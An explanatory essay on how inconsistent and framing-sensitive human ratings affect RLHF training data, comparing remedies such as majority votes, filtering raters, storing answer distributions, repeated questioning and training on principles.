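The largest use of human judgment in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the chatbot to score well with the reward model. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated or nearly repeated items in two collections of such ratings on 100-point scales.

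One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor a harmfulness rating of 100 and gave a rephrased version 0. Of 281 pairs of ratings that people gave to equivalent requests, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. Those ratings cover only three pairs of requests, and the researchers themselves judged which requests were equivalent, so the exact percentage doesn't mean much, though it is harder to dispute that large swings occur.

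One proposal sorts answers into four kinds. A non-attitude comes from someone who has no opinion, and developers should exclude it or give it less weight. A constructed preference is one that the person forms on the spot, so it carries some information but calls for better questions. A measurement artifact, such as an answer from someone who misread the task, requires fixing the task. Only the fourth kind, genuine preferences, should serve as ordinary training data. Consistency checks help with the sorting, but they miss someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", because that person answers consistently while answering a different question from everyone else.

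Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer statistical model could account for all of this with extra terms for people and items, like those in the log-odds model. They reply that the four kinds need different treatment, and that a single continuous scale of noise hides the difference between an answer that contains no information and one that is informative for a given wording. This reply is fair against models that only add noise, but weaker against a model with explicit frame terms, which can represent answers that depend on the wording.

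*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes a learning algorithm that gives less weight to answers that a cognitive bias has probably influenced. It does this by lowering a number that represents how rational the person was when giving each of those answers. In one test where three of every four training answers were biased, the method picked the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with about 2% for versions with a fixed weight.

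That is a large improvement, but the test had correct answers to score against, and moral framing experiments have none. The rationality model also cannot fit the disease problem. With any positive level of rationality, it predicts that people choose the better option more than half the time. A single difference in value therefore cannot produce both 79% and 32%, because one figure implies that the gamble is better and the other that it is worse. Giving both answers less weight leaves the developer with less evidence and does not correct for the framing, whereas a frame term can represent the reversal.

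### What the other remedies do to one item

Developers have simpler options than modeling presentation. The table applies some of them to the philosophers' answers.

| Remedy | Only the "die" wording collected | Both wordings, assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Store the majority answer | Gamble | Gamble, by 56% to 44% |
| Drop items with less than 75% agreement | Item kept, labeled "gamble" | Item dropped |
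| Store the distribution | 79% gamble | 79% and 32%, stored by wording |
| Ask the same people again | Shows who wavers | Shows who wavers and who follows the wording |

These methods detect the framing effect only if the developer has varied the wording, but then even the crude ones give a warning.

Dropping items or people also has drawbacks. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful reversed for 18.6% of requests. The inconsistent raters had been more permissive, with average harm ratings 13 points lower. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that inconsistency biases the results in one direction. The gap could also come partly from the scale, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the others would then favor strict raters over careful ones.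 Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that the filtering produces a better chatbot.

Some evidence suggests that filtering training data can make a reward model worse. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes a test in which developers removed every training example affected by a bias toward formatting such as lists and boldface. The bias shrank, but the reward model's performance on a standard benchmark dropped substantially. In moral data, dropping disputed cases would remove those that show where a person separates acceptable acts from wrong ones.

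Storing the full distribution of answers avoids false consensus. It also gives the model a sensible target, since predicting 85% is exactly right for someone who gives that answer 85% of the time. But a 50:50 split doesn't show whether people are firmly divided or all undecided, and those cases call for different policies. Ghafouri and colleagues regard a person who picks A in 75% of contexts as having a real but weak preference. Recording that preference requires several answers from the same person.

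Repeating a question works well when people waver between answers. If someone gives their usual answer 85% of the time and each answer is independent, the majority of three answers matches it 94% of the time and the majority of five matches it 97% of the time. But if the wording stays the same, repetition only gives a more precise estimate of their usual answer *to that wording*. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers reduce the burden by repeating only a small sample of items. Boerstler and colleagues would reserve repetition for high-stakes decisions, such as those about kidneys rather than candy bars.

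When people's answers shift over time instead of varying randomly, asking the same question again doesn't settle which answer to keep. In their 2025 kidney study, Keswani and colleagues say that giving recent answers more weight suits real changes of view, while training methods that tolerate noise suit random variation. They recommend collecting people's reasons too, because choices alone seldom show which kind of change has occurred.

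The reasons people give for their moral judgments may be less informative than hoped. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), when researchers secretly switched people's answers to moral and political questions, people noticed at the time in only 33% to 50% of cases, compared with 13% for switched photographs of faces. Some went on to defend positions they had not taken.

Asking for considered judgments has a similar weakness, because in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study reflection changed people's verdicts without reducing the effect of order. Redesigning the question may do more. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments, none of them about morality, in which researchers rewrote questions to make people's answers better fit the learning algorithm's assumptions. One rewritten question led the algorithm to learn a better reward function,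 but another did not do so consistently. The risk with moral questions is that answers may fit better because the new question pushes people toward the theory the algorithm assumes.

Whether raters are asked which answer is better or which is worse may also matter. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports that reward models do not treat "best" as simply the opposite of "worst", and suggests that asking raters only which answer is better may leave the models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. The suggestion is untested, but a developer could easily check it by asking some raters which answer is better and others which is worse.

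The remaining option is to train on principles instead of verdicts. This seems attractive because one principle covers many cases, and a person may be surer that killing is a serious wrong than about the right choice in any particular trolley case. But the evidence on whether order affects philosophers' principles is mixed, and a principle that a developer infers from verdicts will reflect whatever influenced those verdicts, including order and framing. People's agreement with a written principle may also depend on its wording.

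Principles are most useful for the moral judgments that seem stable. In Dabbagh's experiment with clearer questions, over 90% of people agreed that saving five lives counts in favor of turning the trolley, whichever case they read first. A developer could therefore ask people directly which features matter and estimate each feature's weight from verdicts collected under randomized wordings and orders. Most of the uncertainty would then be about the weights, and the developer would still have to decide which influences on them to remove.
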